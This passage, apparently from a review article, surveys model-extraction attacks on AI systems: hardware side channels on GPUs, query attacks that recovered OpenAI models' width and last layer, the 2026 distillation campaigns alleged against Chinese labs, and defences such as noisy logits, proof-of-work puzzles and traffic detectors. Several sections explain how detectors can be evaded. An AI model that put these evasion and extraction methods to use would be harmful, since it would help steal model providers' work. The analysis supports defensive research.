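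Physical access is a realistic assumption for such chips, because anyone can buy a camera or other device that contains one and open it. It is much less realistic for a model in a guarded data centre.

Attackers can also read weights, though this is harder. DeepSteal, a 2022 attack that Gao and colleagues discuss, exploits Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip disturbs neighbouring rows. The attacker needs no physical access but must already know the architecture, which an attack like DeepTheft could supply. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a 32-bit weight from power measurements, after the attacker has built reference profiles. *Kraken* (2026) uses a sensor at close range to extract parameters from a GPU's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. It also reports early evidence of leakage from language models at 100 centimetres, through glass.

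### GPUs and language models

Most early attacks targeted ordinary processors or small accelerators, while large models run on GPUs. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 data-centre GPU seven times a second for two minutes. The attacker is another customer sharing the GPU, who can read its sensors without administrator rights.

On eight public language models from four families, the attack identified the family with 89% accuracy on average. Within a family, it identified the number of layers or attention heads every time. With other programs running on the GPU, it still identified the family with about 89% accuracy.

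These tasks are easier than they sound. The training and test recordings came from the same eight models, which were split into families of one, one, two and four. The attack therefore recognises known models and could not have reported a combination of layers and heads that was missing from its list. The largest models had about 3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Meta's largest Llama 3.

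Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained a substitute translation model with the recovered number of layers and heads, and its outputs closely matched the target's. They did not train one with the wrong numbers for comparison, so the benefit of knowing the architecture is unclear. The attack had not recovered the width of one part of the model, but changing that width in the substitute made almost no difference.

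Nvidia responded that operators should turn off these sensor readings for sensitive uses, including GPUs divided between customers. Doing so blocks the attack as described.

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, found a leak between customers who do not share a GPU. Large models often run on several GPUs joined by a fast connection called NVLink, and a customer on one GPU can sometimes see how much data others are sending over it. On a server shared by several users, the attack identified which of 18 known programs was running with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false identifications) of up to 97.78%.

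The researchers also found the leak between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, in one of the few tests in a commercial data centre. They used it to identify which cartoon character a victim was rendering, with a score above 88%. Neither test recovered a network's architecture. The GPUs were old models, the P100 and V100, and Zhang and colleagues left newer versions of the connection for future work.

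ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, uses an antenna to pick up radio signals from a working GPU, so the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine. According to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, it recovers a model's layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy, and the equipment fits in a backpack. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives the range as up to six metres. Both figures are maximums, so a typical attack would do worse.

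Researchers have also looked for leaks of users' text from language-model services. *SparSEEty* (2026), for example, extracts tokens from systems that save work by skipping parts of the model. This is a serious privacy problem, but it does not give the attacker the model's design. *CloakLM* (2026) addresses the more direct threat of someone copying a model from GPU memory while it is in service. A complete copy would include the weights, so the thief would not need to infer anything from timing or power.

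### Getting close to the right machine

The attacks differ most in the access they need:

| Attack | Where the attacker has to be | What else the attacker needs | What the attack recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | On the same processor | Knowledge of the mathematical library | A list of candidate designs |
| Hong and colleagues | On the same computer, with shared memory | The same software version and the search space | The exact design of two targets |
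| Gao and colleagues | On the same computer | Power readings and a similar processor | Layer sequence and settings |
| Gupta and colleagues | At the device | An oscilloscope and a similar device | Settings of a small network |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | On the same GPU | Sensor readings and recordings of each candidate | Which known model is running |
| Zhang and colleagues | On a GPU connected to the victim's | Traffic counters or timings | Which known program is running |
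| Xiao and colleagues | Within about six metres | An antenna | Layer structure |

An attacker who relies on shared hardware must first get a program onto the machine running the target model. Yan, Hong, Gao and their colleagues all assume the attacker can do this, citing earlier research on placing a program next to a chosen victim in a public cloud. None of them found a company's model in a working data centre and recovered its design.

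An attacker is especially unlikely to share a GPU with a very large model. At 16 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3 takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A company that fills whole GPUs has no spare capacity on them to rent to a stranger. It might still share connections or buildings with others, but none of these studies documents how the leading AI companies house their models. Smaller companies that rent part of a GPU, or run their models on ordinary cloud processors, are more exposed.

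Real services also produce messier signals because they typically combine requests from many customers and split a large model across several chips. A recording would therefore mix different inputs and different parts of the network. Competing work can also interfere substantially, as DeepTheft's drop to 46.71% under heavy load shows, although an attacker who can record the same network many times could average out some of the noise. An antenna in a room full of GPUs would probably face a similar problem.

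Laboratory researchers also built the target themselves, so they can compare a reconstruction with the original and report that it is 99% correct. A thief who recovers a plausible list of layers has no known architecture to compare it with.

The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to call real data centres safe. An attacker who only reads power or temperature sensors does not disturb the victim's program, so a successful theft might leave little trace. Researchers also continue to find ways to break the isolation between users of the same GPU. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites two papers on this from 2026, one of which attacks the partitioning that Nvidia built to keep users isolated.

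## What has been taken from commercial models

Researchers have learned exact facts about commercial models through ordinary queries, but none of the hardware studies recovered a company's model from a working data centre. In 2024, two research teams used queries to measure the width of OpenAI's language models, and one of them also recovered a complete layer of weights. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused rivals of copying their models' behaviour, which is less exact than those findings but much more useful.

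### Counting the numbers behind the scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length is the model's *width*. In the original LLaMA models, a hidden vector of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers produces 32,000 scores. The last step is a single matrix multiplication,

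**z** = *W* **h**,

where **h** is the hidden vector, *W* holds the last layer's weights with one row per token, and **z** is the list of logits.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the logits give the width away. Take a model with a vocabulary of four words and a width of two. The rows of *W* are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "fish" and (2, −1) for "bird". Three prompts produce these logits:

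| Prompt | Hidden vector | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The attacker sees only the last four columns. Row C equals 0.8 times row A plus 0.4 times row B, and the logits for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of those two rows. The attacker concludes that the model computes the four logits from two numbers, so its width is two. If the width were three, some prompt would have produced logits that are not a weighted sum of rows A and B.

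The *rank* of the table is the number of rows that are not mixtures of the others. It equals the width if the attacker collects enough rows and the hidden vectors vary in every direction. Because rounding errors prevent any real row from being an exact mixture, the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows spread in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the drop came within one or two places of that number.

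The method measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than its full width. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, Carlini and colleagues got 757. Khilar (*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, 2026) built a toy model with a width of 64 whose inputs varied in only eight dimensions, and the method returned 40.

The same table reveals most of *W*. In the example, the attacker can tell that the "fish" score is always the sum of the "cat" and "dog" scores, but can't recover the hidden vectors, because doubling them and halving *W* gives the same scores. For a model 2,048 wide, this ambiguity is about 4.2 million unknown numbers. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which roughly halves the ambiguity, as Khilar explains. Vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere, and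 fitting its shape determines *W* except for a rotation. No query can reveal the rotation, because rotating the hidden vectors one way and *W* the other leaves every output the same.

### Reading scores that the service hides

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all its logits. OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to any token's logit to encourage or block particular words.

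An attacker can combine the two features. Adding a large bias *B* to an unlikely token *i* pushes it into the top five, where the attacker can compare it with the token *R* that was originally likeliest:

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = (*y*ᵢ − *y*_R) − *B*,

where *y* is the log-probability that the service returns. (The paper's version has the sign of *B* reversed.) Suppose the logits are 5 for *R* and −2 for *i*. With a bias of 20, *i* rises to 18, the two log-probabilities differ by 13, and subtracting 20 gives the true gap of −7.

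*R* takes one of the five places, so each query reveals four new scores. A complete list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Finding the width takes far fewer queries than recovering the layer, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024:

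| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Carlini and colleagues write that their attack to recover the layer also worked on all five models, but their results list it as not carried out on the last three, to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in tests on public models.

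Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values of those outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true width to be 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. The first reason is weak, since the width of babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the four original LLaMA widths (5,120 and 6,656) are not powers of two.

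Finlayson and colleagues inferred from gpt-3.5-turbo's width of 4,096 that it probably uses about 7 billion parameters at a time, like most known models of that width. It could have many more in total if it is a mixture-of-experts model. They doubt that the width would help a competitor much, and see the leak partly as a benefit to customers. The set of outputs a model can produce identifies the model, so customers could use that set to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model.

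For a model the size of Llama 3, knowing the width would cut a brute-force search from the 1,000 candidates listed earlier to 100, and its cost from about $85 billion to $8.5 billion.

### Why the attack stopped at one layer

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%.

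Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the layers below the last one, because those layers are not linear. Khilar argues that the outputs may not contain enough information to recover them. In the same toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, as could the number of neurons.

That proportion is weak evidence about real models, because it results from letting the inputs vary in only eight of 64 dimensions. A model that used more of its width would have fewer weights that an attacker can't recover. Someone who wants a working copy doesn't need the weights that never affect the output, but without them an attacker can't establish exactly what the company built. Equivalent designs caused the same problem for image classifiers.

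Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can set a bias and see log-probabilities in the same query. Separating the two features therefore helps, but it doesn't stop the attack completely, because an attacker can still adjust the bias until a different token comes first. Finlayson and colleagues add that once someone has mapped a model's possible outputs, getting each further list of scores takes far fewer queries, and the map can be shared.

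Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have since restricted log-probabilities. The NightVision attack by Ellis and colleagues, which works with this restricted access, would cost more than $200,000. Finding the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models with the 2024 attack cost $200 and $800. These costs are for different models, but the restrictions seem to have raised the price several hundredfold.

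Libon and colleagues also describe changes that make a model's behaviour harder to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of the model's answer.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American laboratories, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company,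 High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries targeted |
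|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. Accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which helps explain why such traffic can be hard to spot. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

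Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with supporting evidence from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

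This account is specific, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic published counts, descriptions of its methods and one prompt that approximates those it saw, but not the underlying logs. The evidence Anthropic describes mainly concerns who sent the queries. How the companies used the answers is a further inference, best supported for MiniMax, whose activity matched its public product plans.

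Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators in June. It said that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

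By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.AI). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The alleged methods include using stolen credit cards, secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, and buying transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

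### Official support and Chinese replies

The US government has largely endorsed the accusations. According to the security association ASIS, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that foreign companies, particularly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies advised American companies to detect such traffic, share information about it and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

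The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This shows that the companies put effort into distillation, but not how much it contributed to the resulting models.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful too. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two OpenAI and Anthropic models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out at the start of that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These entries suggest that the lists combine different periods and kinds of use, but they don't refute the main accusation.

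Chinese responses have mostly attacked the motive behind the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but objects to a competitor using it without permission. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

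### What the answers are worth

A campaign of this kind yields text, and the simplest way for a copier to use it is to train a model to reproduce the answers. According to Anthropic, the companies also used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from the grade it gets. DeepSeek also used Claude to do the grading. A good grader can be more valuable than good example answers, because it lets the copier's model learn from its own attempts.

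Early evidence suggested that imitating a commercial model transfers little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller public models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style and little of its factual knowledge or problem-solving ability. They improved mainly on tasks that were heavily covered in the training examples. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation.

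Reasoning models have made imitation more productive, because a worked solution shows how to break a problem down as well as the answer. Libon and colleagues note that models distilled from leading reasoning models can do well at mathematics and coding for a fraction of the training cost.

For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained a public Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without R1's answers. The competition has only 30 problems, but a gap of more than 25 points between the two training methods is large.

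DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, but OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't give customers the complete reasoning of their models. This would explain a technique Anthropic describes, in which DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such reconstructions may be less useful for training than the original reasoning, since they may leave out the false starts and checks that led to the answer.

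The newer results conflict less with those from 2023 than they seem to, because in both cases models improved most at what the examples covered. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that copying one capability usually takes much less data than copying a model's general behaviour, and that the campaigns against Claude concentrated on a few valuable skills. Kratsios similarly warned of products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks. A copy could match Claude at coding and still be much weaker at tasks the queries didn't cover.

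### What the copier still has to supply

Distillation uses copied answers to refine a base model that can already read and write, but those answers can't replace the model's original training. Even if every exchange in Anthropic's February count contained 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the total would be 160 billion, or about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

Training a base model the size of the largest Llama 3 would cost about $84.5 million at 2026 rental prices, based on the GPU-hours that Wang and colleagues cite. A copier can download public weights instead, as DeepSeek did with Qwen's for its comparison. But a copier that wants to compete with the best closed models needs a base model strong enough to make use of their answers, and may have to train one itself.

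The copier also needs computing power for the later stages, especially reinforcement learning, where the model generates huge numbers of attempts and learns from them. Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. The copier also needs engineers to write the prompts, discard bad answers, build environments where the model can practise, and test the result.

The queries may be one of the smaller expenses. At $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $10,000. The security agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If so, the larger omission is probably the research that other companies paid for, since a company that copies their models' answers doesn't have to discover how to produce them.

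A model trained on another model's outputs keeps its own architecture. DeepSeek's distilled model has Qwen's layers, width and attention heads, although its teacher, R1, is a mixture-of-experts model about 20 times its size. Diao and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model to train student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to train one with 8 billion. They describe this kind of extraction as reproducing valuable abilities without recovering the original's weights or training data.

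The original training recipe stays largely hidden too. Claude's answer to a coding question may show a good way to solve the problem, but it doesn't include the learning rate, the batch size or the mixture of data that Anthropic used. A company that distils Claude doesn't need to infer them, because its settings only have to suit its own model.

### What the counts leave out

Providers can count only the campaigns they detect. Their figures might miss a copier who spread queries thinly over many accounts, or one who bought transcripts from a reseller with real customers. Martindale describes purchased conversations as much harder to stop than direct attacks. The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million in September could therefore reflect more copying, better detection or both. The totals also cover different companies and may overlap.

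The counts could also overstate the copying. Anthropic says resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which makes the two hard to separate. Some employees of the accused companies may have only wanted help with their work. The security agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That may break Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't by itself put Claude's answers into MiniMax's training data.

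Nearly all the published figures come from companies reporting on their rivals. This is hard to avoid, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have their own logs, but both have a commercial interest in attributing a competitor's success to copying. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Others repeat the accusations with more certainty. An analysis in Just Security concludes from the February disclosures that it is "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1.

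Neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation matters to China's AI industry as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and R1. Only the accused companies have the training data to run this test on the models in dispute.

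## How providers raise the cost of extraction

A company that sells a model's answers can't stop customers from keeping them, so most defences try to make copying expensive. The attacker's bill for queries is roughly

cost = answers needed × queries per answer × cost per query.

Providers can raise the first factor by giving less informative answers, the second by adding random noise, and the third by requiring customers to perform a computation. They can also monitor traffic for extraction attempts and restrict the accounts responsible. Each of these measures can make the service worse for honest customers.

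### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to return a label without scores. How much this helps depends on the attacker's inputs. Juuti and colleagues found that withholding scores barely affected how closely substitute models agreed with the digit and traffic-sign classifiers they copied, although adversarial images crafted on those substitutes worked less well. Atli and colleagues found a bird classifier much harder to copy from labels alone, but their attacker had only unrelated photographs to query it with.

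Honest customers lose useful information in either case. For example, a clinic that passes doubtful scans to a doctor needs to know how confident the classifier is.

### Adding noise to the scores

*Caliber*, the August 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, proposes a more gradual measure. The provider adds random noise to the logits it sends to suspicious accounts and leaves other customers' answers alone. The noise is Gaussian, with variance σ², and the program draws it separately for each class. Because the same noise can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's, Wang and colleagues compare σ with *S*, the median gap between a model's two highest logits:

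*v* = σ² / *S*².

The earlier image of a "7" has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "7", "1" and "9". If *S* is 2 and σ is 1, then *v* is 0.25. The noise changes the scores in every answer and puts "1" ahead of "7" in about 8% of them.

An attacker can send the same image repeatedly and average the answers. With *M* queries, the remaining noise has a normalised variance of *v*/*M*. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error. To reduce the noise to a usable level *v*_use, the attacker therefore needs

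*M* ≥ *v* / *v*_use

queries for each input. Suppose the attacker can tolerate a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1. Then *v*_use is 0.25²/2², or about 0.0156, and *M* is at least 16. Halving the error again would take 64 queries. At $0.001 per query, 16 queries for each of 25,000 images would cost $400, compared with $25 for one query each. The defence multiplies the bill by 16, but the bill was small to begin with.

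Wang and colleagues tested this on a classifier of 100 kinds of object, with enough noise to reduce its accuracy by a quarter. A substitute trained on one noisy answer per image was 50.0% accurate. Averaging four answers per image raised its accuracy to 56.9%, and averaging 16 raised it to 60.4%. Without the defence, the substitute reached 60.5%.

The provider can block this method by calculating the noise from the input, so that the same image always gets the same noise. Sixteen identical queries then return the same wrong answer, and averaging them doesn't correct it. In the test, the substitute's accuracy stayed at 50.3%. To average out the noise, an attacker would need different inputs with nearly the same true answer, since each gets its own noise. Wang and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could produce them.

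### Why the bound doesn't cover copying a model

The bound applies to recovering one clean answer, which a copier doesn't need. Noise may push the answer for one picture of a "7" towards "1" and the answer for another towards "9", but a network trained on thousands of such pictures learns mostly what they have in common. Training therefore removes some of the noise without repeated queries.

In the experiments, noise reduced the target's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, but with one query per image, the accuracy of a substitute with the same architecture fell only from 61.0% to 50.2%. The copy was more accurate than the noisy answers it learned from. If the provider flagged an honest customer by mistake, that customer would get worse predictions than the thief's copy makes.

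The defence did better on multiple-choice questions for language models. Three smaller student models gained between 3.1 and 7.0 percentage points from 12,042 clean answers. When the defence cut the target's accuracy by a quarter, the two larger students gained nothing and the smallest gained 2.3 points. When it cut accuracy by only 5%, the largest student kept its whole gain. The defence therefore gave useful protection only when it made the target's answers much worse.

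The bound also assumes that the attacker has no estimate of the clean answer. An attacker with a half-trained substitute has one, and combining that estimate with the noisy answers could reduce the average number of queries, but not the worst-case number.

Wang and colleagues write that "a lower bound on the query complexity of extraction remains open". A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because it shows that a certain number of queries is enough. A provider could promise that a query limit protects its model only if a lower bound showed that every attack, including those nobody has thought of, needs more queries than the limit allows.

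Most existing theory covers simpler models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes upper bounds for linear classifiers, and *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that the number of queries needed for complete extraction is unknown for many types of model. Jagielski and colleagues' exponential lower bound applies to networks they built for the proof.

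A general lower bound on queries is hard to state because it depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with enough labelled images can train an accurate classifier without sending any queries. Jagielski and colleagues reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images and 250 answers, so no lower bound for that case can exceed 250. A useful theorem would have to assume limits on the attacker's data and prior knowledge, which a provider can't observe.

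### Demanding computation for each query

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense that leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each batch. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer looks for an ending that makes the string's hash (a fixed-length number that looks random) begin with *k* zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the server can check the result by computing one hash. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each additional zero doubles that number.

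The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much an account's queries have revealed. To measure this, the provider trains 50 to 250 extra models on its own data and has them vote on each query. A near-unanimous vote means the answer reveals little, while a split vote means it reveals more. The provider adds up these amounts and compares the total with that of a typical customer who has sent the same number of queries. If the difference is *x*, the time needed to solve the puzzle is proportional to 1.0075ˣ, so a difference of 1,000 makes the puzzle take about 830 times as long as a difference of 100.

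The results for CIFAR-10 show who pays. The last column gives the accuracy of a substitute trained on the answers.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| MixMatch attack, relevant images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets, unrelated images | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
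| Data-free attack, synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The most successful attacker faced no greater penalty than an ordinary customer. The puzzles penalise images unlike the training data, so they might also penalise an honest customer with unusual photographs. The penalty is also small in money terms, since 24 hours of puzzles would cost $72 even at the GPU price of $3 an hour.

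An attacker could also open several accounts, each starting with a low total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the provider could then base each puzzle's difficulty on that query alone, but they did not test this. For a large language model, running 50 extra models on every query would probably cost the provider far more than the puzzles cost the attacker.

### Spotting extraction in the traffic

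PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, looks for extraction attacks by measuring distances between an account's queries. For each new image, it measures the distance to the closest earlier image that the target model put in the same class. In ordinary use these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, but attackers who create images by shifting old ones in fixed steps produce many nearly equal distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a normal distribution, and raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

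On the digit classifier, PRADA detected two of the attacks within 140 queries and the 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, the threshold that avoided false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold raised many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached, because these legitimate images were similar to one another.

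Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew how PRADA worked could evade detection by sending 3 to 10 times as many additional queries. For one attack on the digit classifier, that meant 15,874 queries instead of 1,600, or $16 instead of $1.60. Spreading the queries over enough accounts would also evade detection, because PRADA examines each account separately. Dziedzic and colleagues add that PRADA doesn't generalise to attacks that use only natural images, such as Knockoff Nets.

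PRADA also works poorly on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied its original procedure to language-model queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help identify attackers.

Their own detector, from June 2026, examines a window of 1,500 queries at once, from one account or many. A language model turns each query into a vector, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. The detector then compares the window with past traffic that the provider believes to be normal:

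difference = similarity within the window + similarity within normal traffic − 2 × similarity between the two,

where each similarity is an average over pairs of queries. If both sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero. The provider compares many pairs of normal samples and sets the alarm at the level that only 5% of them exceed. It needs no examples of attacks.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, using three random seeds.

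| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A rival method caught 70.5% of the windows in which 5% of the queries were attack queries, but it raised false alarms on 14.2% of normal windows. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, a provider that handles a billion queries a day would examine about 670,000 windows and get about 2,000 false alarms.

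The detector works much better with larger windows. In a separate test on five of the pairings, it caught only 1.2% of cases with 5% attack traffic when windows held 100 queries, compared with 74.4% when they held 1,500. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged less than half a window each, so a provider would have to pool traffic from many accounts to detect such a campaign this way. If it pooled accounts at random, honest queries would probably swamp the attack, so it would first need other evidence that the accounts belong together, such as payment details or IP addresses.

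Attackers can also choose queries that look more like ordinary traffic. In one test, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, but it also reduced the substitute model's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Stronger attackers might lose less accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the provider has to know what normal traffic looks like. When 5% of the reference traffic came from attackers, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%. Attackers who had gone unnoticed for months could contaminate the reference traffic by accident.

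The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues makes detection harder by using batches of only 50 queries. The benchmark covers six attacks and ten defences, and its detection tests use two of the attacks, with 1,000 queries each. SeqKD draws its questions from a fixed pool, mostly real users' requests, while QEDKS starts from a few questions and generates templates and follow-ups.

| Detector | SeqKD batches detected | QEDKS batches detected | False alarms |
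|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Guo and Dong's | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT, an earlier detector | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

The detectors recognised unusual query patterns rather than theft itself, so they missed almost all of the attack that used ordinary requests. The false-alarm figures are very weak evidence, because the test had only four normal batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

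### Answers that are harder to learn from

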